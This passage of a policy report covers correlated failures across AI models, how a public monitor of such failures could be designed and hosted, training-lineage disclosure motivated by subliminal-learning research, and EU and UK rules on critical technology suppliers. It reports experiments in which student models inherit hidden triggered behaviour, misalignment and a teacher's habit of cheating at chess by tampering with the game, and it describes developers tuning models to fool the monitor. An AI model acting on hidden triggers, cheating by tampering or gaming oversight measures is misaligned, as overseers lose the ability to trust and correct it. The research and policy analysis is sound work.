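Part of the effect remained, since the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also rechecked its best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers had seemed to fall into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. In the data the original researchers shared with them, 90.2% of answers used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The models were at least as repetitive as the original study had claimed, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Changing the prompt made answers more varied, so a monitor that used only one wording could exaggerate how alike the products built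 on these models are.

Neither study measured how alike people's answers to the same requests would be. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's answers did. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measures agreement among models and among human readers on the same scale. A human baseline is easy to understand, but the result depends on which people the monitor chooses. Pharmacists trained at one university will agree more than pharmacists from twenty countries, so models will look less alike when compared with the first group.

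### When some questions are harder

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same kind of leaderboard data and found that much of the excess agreement disappeared. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so he had no obvious reason to play down the problem.

Jo and colleagues changed the null model, which estimates how often independent systems would agree. Earlier null models accounted for each system's accuracy. The new one also accounts for question difficulty, using item response theory, a method for designing and scoring exams. It estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty, and uses both to predict how likely the system is to answer correctly. They applied it to each answer option separately, so it also accounts for tempting wrong answers such as Sydney. They then subtracted the predictions from the actual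 results and checked whether two systems' remaining errors still coincided.

On Stanford's data, the remaining correlations were far smaller than under the older null models, and some that had been strongly positive became slightly negative. The correlations also shrank on Hugging Face's data, but a clearer pattern remained. The models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and model families better than the subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that the Hugging Face models show some monoculture and that Stanford's data are inconclusive.

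Goel and colleagues had reported that difficulty was not a significant confounder. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies asked different questions. Goel and colleagues asked whether difficulty explained why better models err more alike, and checked whether similarity rose on harder questions. Jo and colleagues asked how much of the agreement would remain if models merely found the same questions hard.

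The result also depends on which models are in the sample. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked almost independent, and similarity emerged only as other companies' models were added. If every model in the sample fails a question because they all learned from the same flawed textbook, the method attributes the failures to the question's difficulty. The shared flaw can be detected only if the sample includes a model that learned from a different textbook. Jo and colleagues also trained 40 random forests, a simple type of prediction program, on identical census records. Analysed alone, these near-copies did not look correlated either.

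So a monitor that tested only the leading companies' models might report that all was well precisely because they were all alike.

### Any agreement can be explained away

The paper's first theorem is that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, there is some null model under which the systems count as independent. The two models from the earlier example, which were both wrong on 20 questions out of 100, illustrate this.

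| Out of 100 questions | Observed | Expected from accuracy alone | Expected if a quarter are hard | Expected with four kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 49 | 59 | 60 |
| Only the first right | 10 | 21 | 11 | 10 |
| Only the second right | 10 | 21 | 11 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 9 | 19 | 20 |

Based on accuracy alone, two independent models would both be wrong on nine of the 100 questions, which leaves 11 of the 20 shared failures to explain. But suppose that a quarter of the questions are hard, and that each model gets 16% of these right and 88% of the rest. Each still scores 70% overall, but independent models would both be wrong on about 19 questions, which leaves only about one shared failure to explain.

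The last column is the extreme case. It sorts the questions into those both models get right, those both get wrong, those only the first gets right and those only the second gets right. A question's kind then determines how each model does on it, so once the kind is known, the first model's answer adds no information about the second's, and the two are independent by definition. This takes at most four kinds of question for two models, eight for three and 1,024 for ten.

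Few people would accept the last column as an explanation, since it only renames the results. The third column is more reasonable, but its merit depends on why the hard questions are hard. The models may just have reached the limits of medical knowledge if doctors also disagree about these questions, or they may have picked up the same error from the same source if doctors find them easy. Jo and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use what they know about the subject to decide which explanations are acceptable before looking for the best fit, and to report results under several null models.

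The choice of null model changes how shared failures are explained, but not the harm they cause. If three identical hiring filters wrongly reject the same people, someone could attribute the errors to applications that were hard to judge, but those people would still have no job. A monitor should therefore always publish the raw number of shared failures next to any adjusted figure.

### A measure based on compression

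Ideally, a monitor would also work for tasks without an answer key. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared failures from ordinary text. They gave the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to 38 models (703 pairs) and collected about 190,000 responses.

Their measure uses file compression, which saves space by storing repeated patterns only once. Suppose two responses each compress to 100 bytes. If a file containing both compresses to 105 bytes, the second response adds hardly any new patterns, and the distance between them is 0.05 (5 / 100). If the combined file compresses to 180 bytes, the distance is 0.8. The researchers also shuffled each response at random and measured the distance again. This let them remove the part of the distance that came only from which characters the responses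 used, and keep the part that came from the order of those characters.

They then gave the models ten unrelated tests with right answers and measured how often each pair chose the same wrong answer, adjusting for the two models' error rates and for how often other models had chosen each wrong answer. Pairs whose text differed more tended to share fewer errors. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held constant, the average correlation between difference in text and shared errors was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122).

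This modest correlation accounts for about 5% of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained. It was negative on all ten tests, but the individual intervals excluded zero on only four. The result also depends on the shuffling correction, since the correlation was weak and positive without it. Even the pairs furthest apart failed together more often than chance would predict, though their excess over chance was only about half that of the closest pairs.

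Distance in meaning, the kind that Jiang and colleagues measured, was no better a guide and had no clear link to shared failures when accuracy was held constant. A monitor that tracked only how similar models' essays and slogans are could therefore miss whether the models fail together, which is what the pharmacist needs to know. The compression measure is easy to compute and can help a monitor choose which pairs to test properly, but it is too weak a basis for certifying that one model is a safe check on another.

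### Forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The outcomes were already known. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models work like a single oracle with some noise.

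The figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because their errors on each question are all measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, although neither had any information or bias. If their forecasts varied independently around 50% by about ten points, and half the events happened, the correlation would still be about 0.96. Spiro says the correlation between human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these questions. The study has no null model to separate a shared bias from events that surprised everyone.

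Spiro also looked for signs that people had begun to copy the models. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, Metaculus users' combined forecasts moved towards those the models would have produced, but no more than the eventual outcomes could explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to copy them.

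### Designing a monitor

Forecasting does have one advantage for a monitor, because no model can have memorised the answer to a question about next spring. A workable test could combine forecasts with new questions that experts write for each round and a secret set that stays the same so that rounds can be compared. Most questions should come from work in which people rely on the answers, such as checking drug interactions. Each question should be asked in several wordings, given what Schaeffer and colleagues found about prompts. A sample of people in the relevant profession should also answer the questions, which would give an estimate of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models.

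The sample has to include a wider range of models than those causing concern. A host could test 60 models, including older ones, small ones and open-weight ones from several countries, and use all of them to estimate how hard each question is, then report separately on the ten that people use most. With 3,000 questions and five attempts at each, a round would produce 900,000 answers, nearly five times the number of open-ended responses Tieman and Markou collected.

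A measure of how concentrated use is would also help. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, borrow one from ecology called the effective number. Ten models with equal shares of use count as ten, but two models with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. Hodel and West trained groups of small models repeatedly on each group's own output. Over ten rounds, a group of four did better on average than a single model or a group of 16, although the single model was best at first. Those models were tiny by current standards, and each had learned from different data. In the real market, two near-identical products would count as two unless the monitor first counted models that fail alike as one.

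The host should publish its null models before each round. Otherwise, after seeing the results, a developer could defend itself by proposing a richer null model, or a critic could attack the developer by proposing a simpler one. Two null models would be enough to start with, one that accounts only for accuracy and one that also accounts for difficulty.

A round every three months would catch most major releases. The host should test all the models within a few days, so that hosted models have little time to change. It should publish each model's right and wrong answers question by question, with the wording of retired questions, so that others can try their own null models.

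A bad reading should lead to an investigation before any restriction. The host could set the thresholds beforehand and require two bad rounds in a row, since some readings will be high by chance.

| Reading for the most-used models | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Many shared failures, but no excess under either null model | The questions are hard for models generally | Warn users that a second model is a poor check on these subjects |
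| Excess only when the null model ignores difficulty | Hard questions, or a sample of models that are too alike | Compare with people's errors and add more varied models |
| Excess under both null models | The models probably share a cause of error | Give developers the failed questions and look for common data or parent models |

If the leading chatbots all say the same two drugs are safe to take together when pharmacists know they aren't, the host should tell the developers and the medicines regulator at once, whatever the overall correlation. A regulator might eventually use repeated bad readings to decide how far banks or hospitals may rely on similar systems, but a monitor can be useful even if its readings are never used that way.

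### Who could run it

Kim and colleagues suggest that leaderboards continuously track correlation between models, since they already ask many models the same questions. This would be the quickest way to begin. But leaderboards have no public mandate, and their operators can stop at any time or lose the cooperation of a developer that dislikes its results. The Frontier Model Forum has better access to the leading developers, but it would have to publish findings about its own members' products.

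Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, is a more natural public host. It tests advanced models and publishes some of its findings, and Tieman and Markou ran their ten tests with Inspect, the institute's free testing software. But it isn't a regulator and relies on developers' cooperation for access to models before release. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is in a similar position. It tests models under voluntary agreements and helps to develop standards.

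Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, either to check compliance or to investigate systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to such risks. But the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a developer could object to a request made only to compare its model's errors with a competitor's. The Office could avoid that dispute by buying access to public models, as any customer can.

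Neither these bodies nor the authorities that oversee particular uses have a duty to measure how alike models are. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit each year, which compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. Kim and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied correlations between the tools. If the city also had every auditor run the tool on the same few thousand invented résumés, it could count how many suitable applicants every tool rejects. This would be narrower than a general monitor, but it would measure something much closer to decisions that affect people.

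### Access and terms of service

A monitor doesn't need a model's weights or training data. Tieman and Markou reached 29 of their 38 models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, and the rest directly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But a developer can withdraw an old model, which breaks the comparison with earlier rounds, or offer its newest one only to selected customers.

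Another problem is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. Measuring errors doesn't do that, but publishing several hundred thousand answers would help someone train a copy. The host could publish only which option each model chose and give the full text to researchers who agree not to train on it. Written permission from developers would be safer than relying on a favourable reading of the terms, but a developer could threaten to refuse permission in order to influence what the monitor publishes. A public body with a legal right to test the models would avoid this problem.

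### Tuning to the test

If readings affect sales, developers will try to improve them. They might train on the questions, so the host should keep the core secret and replace part of the set each round. More subtly, they might make a model choose at random among wrong options whenever it is unsure. In the example with 100 questions, the two models would then choose the same wrong option on about seven of the 20 that both get wrong, instead of 12. Their score on the measure used by Kim and colleagues would fall from 60% to about 33%, but both would still fail the same 20 questions. The pharmacist would notice more often that her two chatbots disagreed, but a student whose exam answers depended on them would be no better off. Publishing how many questions both models fail, alongside how often their wrong answers match, would expose this.

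As models become more accurate they agree more, because more of their answers are correct, and this is no cause for concern. CAPA and the other adjusted measures allow for it, but they become less reliable when few errors remain. Two models that each answer 98% of 3,000 questions correctly make only 60 mistakes each, and if those mistakes were independent, the models would be expected to share about one. Twelve shared mistakes would be about ten times the expected number, but the finding would rest on twelve questions, and a few badly written ones could account for it. The host would have to keep adding harder questions and check its answer key whenever all the models appear to be wrong.

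Most of the evidence so far comes from models that were less accurate than today's. The leaderboard studies used models from 2024 or earlier, while the 38 models in Tieman and Markou's study include some from 2026. The studies each used different models and a different measure, so they can't show whether the rise in similarity that Goel and colleagues found has continued, but a monitor that repeated one method could.

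Monitoring would still not show why two models are alike. On Stanford's leaderboard, a Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, about 22% of the whole set. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. One company may have built on the other's model or trained on its answers, but an outsider with only the test results cannot check.

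## Disclosing which models a model was trained on, from mid-2025

A developer could publish its model's training lineage, a record of the other models and model-generated data used to train it. This could help explain why the model makes the same mistakes as another company's. The case for requiring such records became much stronger in July 2025, when Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described subliminal learning. They found that one model can acquire a trait from another's outputs even when nobody can see any connection between the outputs and the trait.

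The finding matters because developers often use distillation, which trains a cheaper model (the student) on the outputs of a large one (the teacher), to give the student most of the teacher's ability. A careful developer checks those outputs before training and removes anything harmful. If traits can pass through outputs that look clean, this check is not enough, and anyone who relies on the student also needs to know which teacher the developer used.

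### Owls from numbers

Cloud and colleagues instructed a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy, which never received the owl instruction, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% without this training, according to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026), which covered the study when *Nature* published a revised version.

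Students also picked up misbehaviour this way. Those trained on numbers from teachers with harmful tendencies sometimes encouraged violence or crime, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu* reports that the researchers also used filtered code and solutions to simple maths problems in place of numbers.

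Several checks narrowed down the cause. Showing a model the teacher's outputs without training it on them had no effect, so the numbers did not contain a message that any model could read. Shuffling the numbers between replies greatly weakened the transfer, which suggests that the transfer didn't depend only on how often certain numbers appeared. The preference did not transfer from a GPT-4.1 teacher to a student from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models.

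### Why the starting point matters

A hypothetical model with two weights, both starting at 0, illustrates how training on numbers can change a model's preference for owls. Its preference is the sum of the two weights, and the number it writes is the first weight plus twice the second. Raising both weights to 0.1 in a copy makes it a teacher that prefers owls, and also changes the number it writes from 0 to 0.3.

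A student starts from the original weights and is trained only to write 0.3. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so the second weight changes twice as much as the first. The student ends up with weights of 0.06 and 0.12, which make it write 0.3 but also raise its liking for owls to 0.18.

| How the number depends on the weights | Number to copy | Student's weights | Student's liking for owls |
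|---|---|---|---|
| Both models: first plus twice second | 0.3 | 0.06 and 0.12 | +0.18 |
| Both models: first minus twice second | −0.1 | −0.02 and 0.04 | +0.02 |
| Teacher: first plus twice second; student: first minus twice second | 0.3 | 0.06 and −0.12 | −0.06 |

If teacher and student start out identical, the student's preference for owls can rise or stay the same but cannot fall, whatever the link between weights and numbers. It can rise or fall if they start out different. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for real networks. If a student has the same starting weights as its teacher, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

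But training takes many steps, and the proof covers only one. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed the whole training of a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits, and the student learned only to copy the teacher's spare outputs for images of random noise. The student then read 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

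The changes that helped the student copy the spare outputs were almost unrelated to those that would help it read digits, but the two agreed slightly in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part that agreed, the student copied the spare outputs as well as before but read only 10% of digits correctly. The student still read 49% correctly when they tried a proposed remedy that keeps it close to its original behaviour early in training.

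Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher model's internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns to shift its own activity in nearly the same direction. When the researchers cancelled this shift while the teacher wrote numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. Different models represent cats with different directions, which would explain why the preference passes so poorly between them.

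### Relatives and strangers

The same-base limit is less strict than it first seemed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used Pythia, a set of small open research models, some of which differ in only one respect. The study counted how often a student whose teacher loved an animal favoured that animal more than did every student in a comparison group whose teachers had no such preference.

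| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Typical rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

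Transfer between unrelated models is therefore possible, but usually rare and weak when the student sees only numbers. In another family, OLMo, the gap between related and unrelated models was smaller. The typical rise was 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model, and 2.5 when they had different starting weights and data. The experiments mostly used very small models, and some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

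The limit matters most for families of open-weight models. Suppose one company turns an open-weight model into a coding assistant, and another turns the same model into a maths tutor for schools. The tutor's maker trains it on 200,000 worked solutions written by the coding assistant, after checking that every one is correct. If the coding assistant tends to cheat on tasks it can't finish, the tutor may learn to cheat too, and no check of the solutions would reveal the problem. A developer that uses one version of its own model to write training data for the next runs the same risk.

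When developers' base models were trained separately, a trait is more likely to pass between them through the meaning of the text. Draganov and colleagues passed preferences between model families using ordinary answers, after filtering out every reference to the favoured subject. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) later reported that people and AI judges could often still spot the preference in those answers. Better filtering could therefore help when the base models were trained separately, but models that share a base also need a record of which models were trained on which others' outputs.

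### Which training methods pass traits on

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was mostly a by-product of one training method, in which the developer trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests, transfer was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

Feng and colleagues found that this result came partly from poorly chosen training settings. After they adjusted the size of the training steps for each adapter, smaller adapters passed on more of the trait. When a student model trained on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats, it named the cat 87% of the time with the smallest adapter, but only 3% of the time when all its weights were changed. Changing all the weights could also pass on the trait, but it took far more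 data. This is a problem for small companies, because an adapter is the cheap way to customise an open-weight model.

A tester who leaves out the standing instructions a student model was trained with could easily miss an inherited trait. In Nief and colleagues' tests, one student model named the wolf in 50% of its answers with those instructions, but in only 13% with no instructions. The original model had named it in 9%.

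A student model can become misaligned without training on anything its misaligned teacher wrote. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), students wrote their own answers to harmless questions, and the teacher only scored how likely it would have been to write each word. These students became more misaligned than students that imitated the teacher's answers.

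Tang and colleagues found that a similar method also transferred an animal preference between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, with no consistent advantage for related models in their main comparison. But some of this transfer came through the animal names themselves. The teacher models gave those names a higher probability even where the text didn't mention animals, and when the researchers left the names out of the training signal, almost nothing passed from one Pythia model to a larger one.

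### Skills, conditional behaviour and cheating

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more complex than a harmless fondness for owls, always with a teacher and student from the same base model. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%, compared with 95% for the teacher. In a weaker version of the experiment, the student's accuracy rose to 44%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 27%.

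They also gave a teacher a hidden behaviour that appeared only when a request contained a certain trigger. The student, trained on numbers, showed the behaviour in 23.5% of requests with the trigger and in none without it. Finally, they used a teacher that cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of teachers that had not been made to cheat.

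None of the students matched its teacher, and the results depended heavily on the training method. A student learned a made-up mathematical rule when trained on the teacher's word probabilities, but learned nothing useful about it when trained on the teacher's words alone. Still, the chess result suggests that subliminal learning is not limited to examples about animals.

A trait can also change as it passes from teacher to student. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student models on numbers generated by teacher models that expressed either love or hatred of cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named the cat 42% of the time and students of the cat-hating teachers 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The students had mostly picked up the topic but not the teacher's attitude to it. An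 image generator that used one of these students to interpret its prompts also drew more cats. A developer who looks only for the teacher's exact fault, or only in text, may therefore miss what the student inherited.

### Finding an inherited trait afterwards

Amjith and colleagues also identified traits from the student's weights by subtracting the base model's weights and working out which words the difference makes more likely. This worked for nearly every student, including for traits that never showed up in the generated images. The method requires the weights of both models, so it works for open-weight families but not for a customer who can only send questions to a chatbot.

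*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for a trait without knowing what it is. One teacher model produces datasets on several tasks, a separate copy of the base model is trained on each, and the resulting weight changes are compared. A skill such as coding should change the weights by different amounts on different tasks, while a trait unrelated to the tasks should change them by about the same amount each time.

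Suppose training on three datasets moves the weights by 7, 1 and 1 in one direction, and by 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 in another. The average change is three times larger in the first direction. But the method divides each average by its variance, which gives about 0.4 for the first and 150 for the second, so the steadier change scores higher. The researchers then exaggerate that change and see what the model starts to talk about. In tests with animal preferences, they found the traits and could remove them with almost no loss of skill.

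The method always produces some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also requires several datasets from the same teacher, which a company can't collect if it doesn't know which teacher its supplier used. This kind of detection therefore complements lineage records but can't replace them.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline in quality when developers repeatedly train new models on text that earlier models generated. Suppose a dialect word appears in 1% of texts, and a model reproduces that rate exactly. If the next model trains on 100 of its texts, there is a 37% chance that none contains the word (0.99 to the 100th power). In that case, later models that train only on generated text can't recover it. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain many rare words and facts.

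Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, explain how model collapse differs from subliminal learning. Collapse always makes models worse, while an inherited trait may be harmless. Collapse also requires no teacher with an unusual trait, and it builds up over several generations, while a trait can pass in one. Several studies they review found that keeping enough human-made data in each round helps prevent collapse. A buyer needs to know how much of the training data came from models to judge the risk of collapse, and which models it came from to trace a trait.

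### What to record, and whom to tell

A lineage record that reflected these findings would cover more than a list of datasets.

| Item | What the developer would record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | Name, version and identifier of every model that wrote, selected or scored training material | Teachers can pass on traits without writing any text |
| Instructions | What the teacher's instructions were, and which instructions the student saw in training | An instruction can create a trait, and the student may show it only under familiar instructions |
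| Shared base | Whether teacher and student come from the same base model, or that this is unknown | Hidden traits usually pass most easily between relatives |
| Generated datasets | Identifier, size, share of all training data, and filters | Others can trace a faulty dataset and judge the risk of collapse |
| Dates | When the teacher produced the material and when the student trained on it | The fault may affect only some versions of the teacher |

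The list includes models that only select training material, since they too can pass on their preferences. In experiments by Aden-Ali and colleagues, which Feng and colleagues repeated, a model with a hidden preference chose examples from an existing dataset, and models trained on those examples acquired the preference. California's AB 2013 covers synthetic data, but a model that only selects or scores text may leave no synthetic dataset to disclose.

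The record is useful only if somebody acts on it. If the coding assistant's maker discovers that its model cheats, it should publish a notice identifying the faulty versions, since it may not know who has used the model or its outputs. The tutor's maker would therefore have a duty to watch for notices about the models the tutor was trained on, test the tutor and tell the schools what it found within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days.

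If the tutor has inherited the fault, fixing it may be fairly simple. Askin and colleagues restored misaligned models by training them on good examples from almost any single subject and type of task, or with a well-behaved teacher model. The tutor may also have been used to train other models, so its maker should publish its own notice. Xie and Hu note that researchers don't yet know whether traits survive several rounds of distillation, so it's unclear how far down the chain this duty should extend.

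### Testing for relationships that nobody declared

A regulator can't rely on records alone, because a developer can leave a teacher model out of them. Monitoring how alike models are can point to suspicious pairs, such as the Google and Writer models whose wrong answers almost always matched. Subliminal learning might provide a test of whether two models share a base model. An inspector could give one model an animal preference, train a copy of the other on numbers the first generates, and see whether the copy picks up the preference.

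At the rates Tang and colleagues found for Pythia, such a test would raise many false alarms. Suppose an inspector tests 100 pairs of models, ten of which share a base. The test would flag 97% of the pairs that share a base, or about ten, and 19% of the 90 unrelated pairs, or about 17. Most of its 27 alarms would therefore be false. Counting only large effects would help, since the typical rise was 35 points for the same model and less than one point for models with different starting weights and data order. But one student in the second group rose by 61 points. The inspector would also need permission to train a copy of the second model, which a developer with closed weights might refuse.

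Even a correct result would show only that two models have a common origin, not whether or when one learned from the other's outputs. Tests therefore work best as a check on records. A strong resemblance gives the regulator a reason to ask for the lineage records, and a developer that expects such tests has less reason to falsify them.

### Secret teachers and text of unknown origin

Developers have two reasons to hide which models they used as teachers. The choice of teacher for each skill is a trade secret because it helps them build a good model. A developer that trained on a competitor's answers may also have broken that competitor's terms of service, in which case an honest disclosure would mean admitting the breach. Companies that copy without permission would therefore be the least likely to cooperate with a rule requiring publication.

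Confidential filing would help somewhat if the regulator checked the records against notices about faulty teacher models and warned the developers of their student models, without telling the teacher's developer whom it had warned. Companies would still worry that the records might be used in court. A legislature could bar the use of these records as evidence of copying, much as it might protect shared safety warnings, but competitors would object that this protects people who took their work.

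The gap may do less damage than it seems. Copying without permission usually happens between companies with different base models, where hidden traits pass least easily through text. Developers in open-weight families have less to hide, and many already name their base model. But visible faults, such as a false claim about a medicine, pass from any model to any other that trains on text containing them.

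Web text is another difficulty, because a developer that collects billions of pages can't tell which chatbot wrote each one. Xie and Hu mention proposals to watermark generated text so that developers can filter it out, but this works only for text whose producer added a watermark. A reasonable rule would require exact records for teachers that a developer chose deliberately, and only an estimate of the share of generated text for web data. Web text may also transmit hidden traits less effectively, since it mixes the output of many models with different bases. This is a guess, and the experiments described above mostly used one teacher at a time and did not test it.

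### Acting before anyone is harmed

None of these studies documents a commercial product harming someone because of a trait inherited this way. The researchers deliberately gave the teacher models their traits, most of which were preferences for animals. Askin and colleagues cite an earlier study of production training pipelines that comes closest to a practical case. In that study, models had learned to cheat on their training tasks, and filtering out the episodes of cheating did not stop later models from becoming misaligned.

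This evidence doesn't justify making every developer publish the full lineage of its models. Requiring a private record is easier to justify, because the record takes little effort to keep during training and may be impossible to reconstruct a year later. The duty to notify users could begin with cases where the teacher and student models share a base model, since the experiments found the strongest hidden transfer there.

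## Rules for many firms relying on one system, from late 2025

Component lists, monitors and lineage records can show that many firms depend on the same AI system, but they don't reduce that dependence. Two areas of law already go further. Financial supervisors can inspect suppliers that many banks rely on, and some American states restrict competitors' use of a shared pricing program. California and New York enacted their pricing laws in October 2025, and the EU named its first critical suppliers a month later.

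Suppose forty mortgage lenders use the same AI model to read surveyors' reports and estimate what houses are worth. If the model goes offline, none of them can approve a loan. If it overvalues houses on flood plains, all forty lend too much against those houses. If the lenders also use one program to suggest their interest rates, borrowers may find the same high rate everywhere. Existing law deals fairly well with outages and with some kinds of shared pricing, but it does very little about shared errors like the flood-plain valuations.

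### Critical suppliers in the European Union

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for computing services. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities collect these registers, so they can see how many firms use the same supplier, which a single firm can't tell from its own contracts.

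ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the three authorities, which cover securities markets (ESMA), banking, and insurance and pensions, then assess each supplier with national supervisors. They look at how important it is to the financial system, whether it supports functions that firms can't do without, and how easily firms could replace it. A supplier they consider critical can object in writing before they make a final decision.

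ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names the first 19 critical suppliers, none of which is a specialist AI developer. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, telecoms companies such as Orange, data-centre operators such as Equinix, consultancies such as Accenture, and the financial data company Bloomberg.

Each critical supplier has a Lead Overseer from one of the three authorities, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. The overseer can demand documents, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. If a supplier withholds information, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. But the overseer can't force the supplier to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks suspend or end their contracts with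 the supplier. This would be hard to do, since a supplier is on the list partly because banks would struggle to replace it.

Many of the suppliers are also American. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU overseers will have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. DORA requires a critical supplier from outside the EU to set up a subsidiary there within a year if financial firms are to keep using it. But that subsidiary may not be able to change software that its parent runs from the United States.

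DORA addresses a real problem. The first annual report under the Act attributed about a third of financial firms' technology failures to outside suppliers, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). In October 2026 a fault at Google Cloud disrupted many European financial institutions for several hours, and in November a Microsoft outage lasted 24 hours, according to Portfolio's *Léptek a hatóságok a történelmi léptékű támadások után* (2026). Both companies had been on the list for about a year when the outages happened. The outages show that oversight can't guarantee against failures, but they don't prove it is useless, since nobody can count the failures it prevented.

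### The British version

Britain's rules arose from the same concern. According to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud and other suppliers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight. In 2023 Parliament gave the Treasury the power to designate such suppliers, and the first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026.

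| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates suppliers | The three EU supervisory authorities | The Treasury, usually on regulators' advice |
| First designations | 19 suppliers, November 2025 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud businesses, July 2026 |
| Who oversees them | One of the three authorities for each supplier | The Bank of England, Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly |
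| Main powers | Information requests, inspections and recommendations | Information requests, assessments and binding rules |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None |

The largest difference is in the regulators' powers. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* notes that British regulators can make and enforce rules specifically for these suppliers, while an EU overseer can only recommend. The British list is much shorter, but the law does not limit its length. All four companies on it are also on the EU's list. The British regulators have signed a memorandum on sharing information about suppliers that several countries oversee.

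### AI developers and the cloud

Neither list covers a specialist AI developer directly. A lender that uses a model through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud is buying from a designated supplier, so overseers can ask how that supplier keeps the service running. If the lender buys the same model directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, its supplier is outside the regime, and the lender has to manage the risk itself. Google is a partial exception because it develops its own models and sells them through its designated cloud business.

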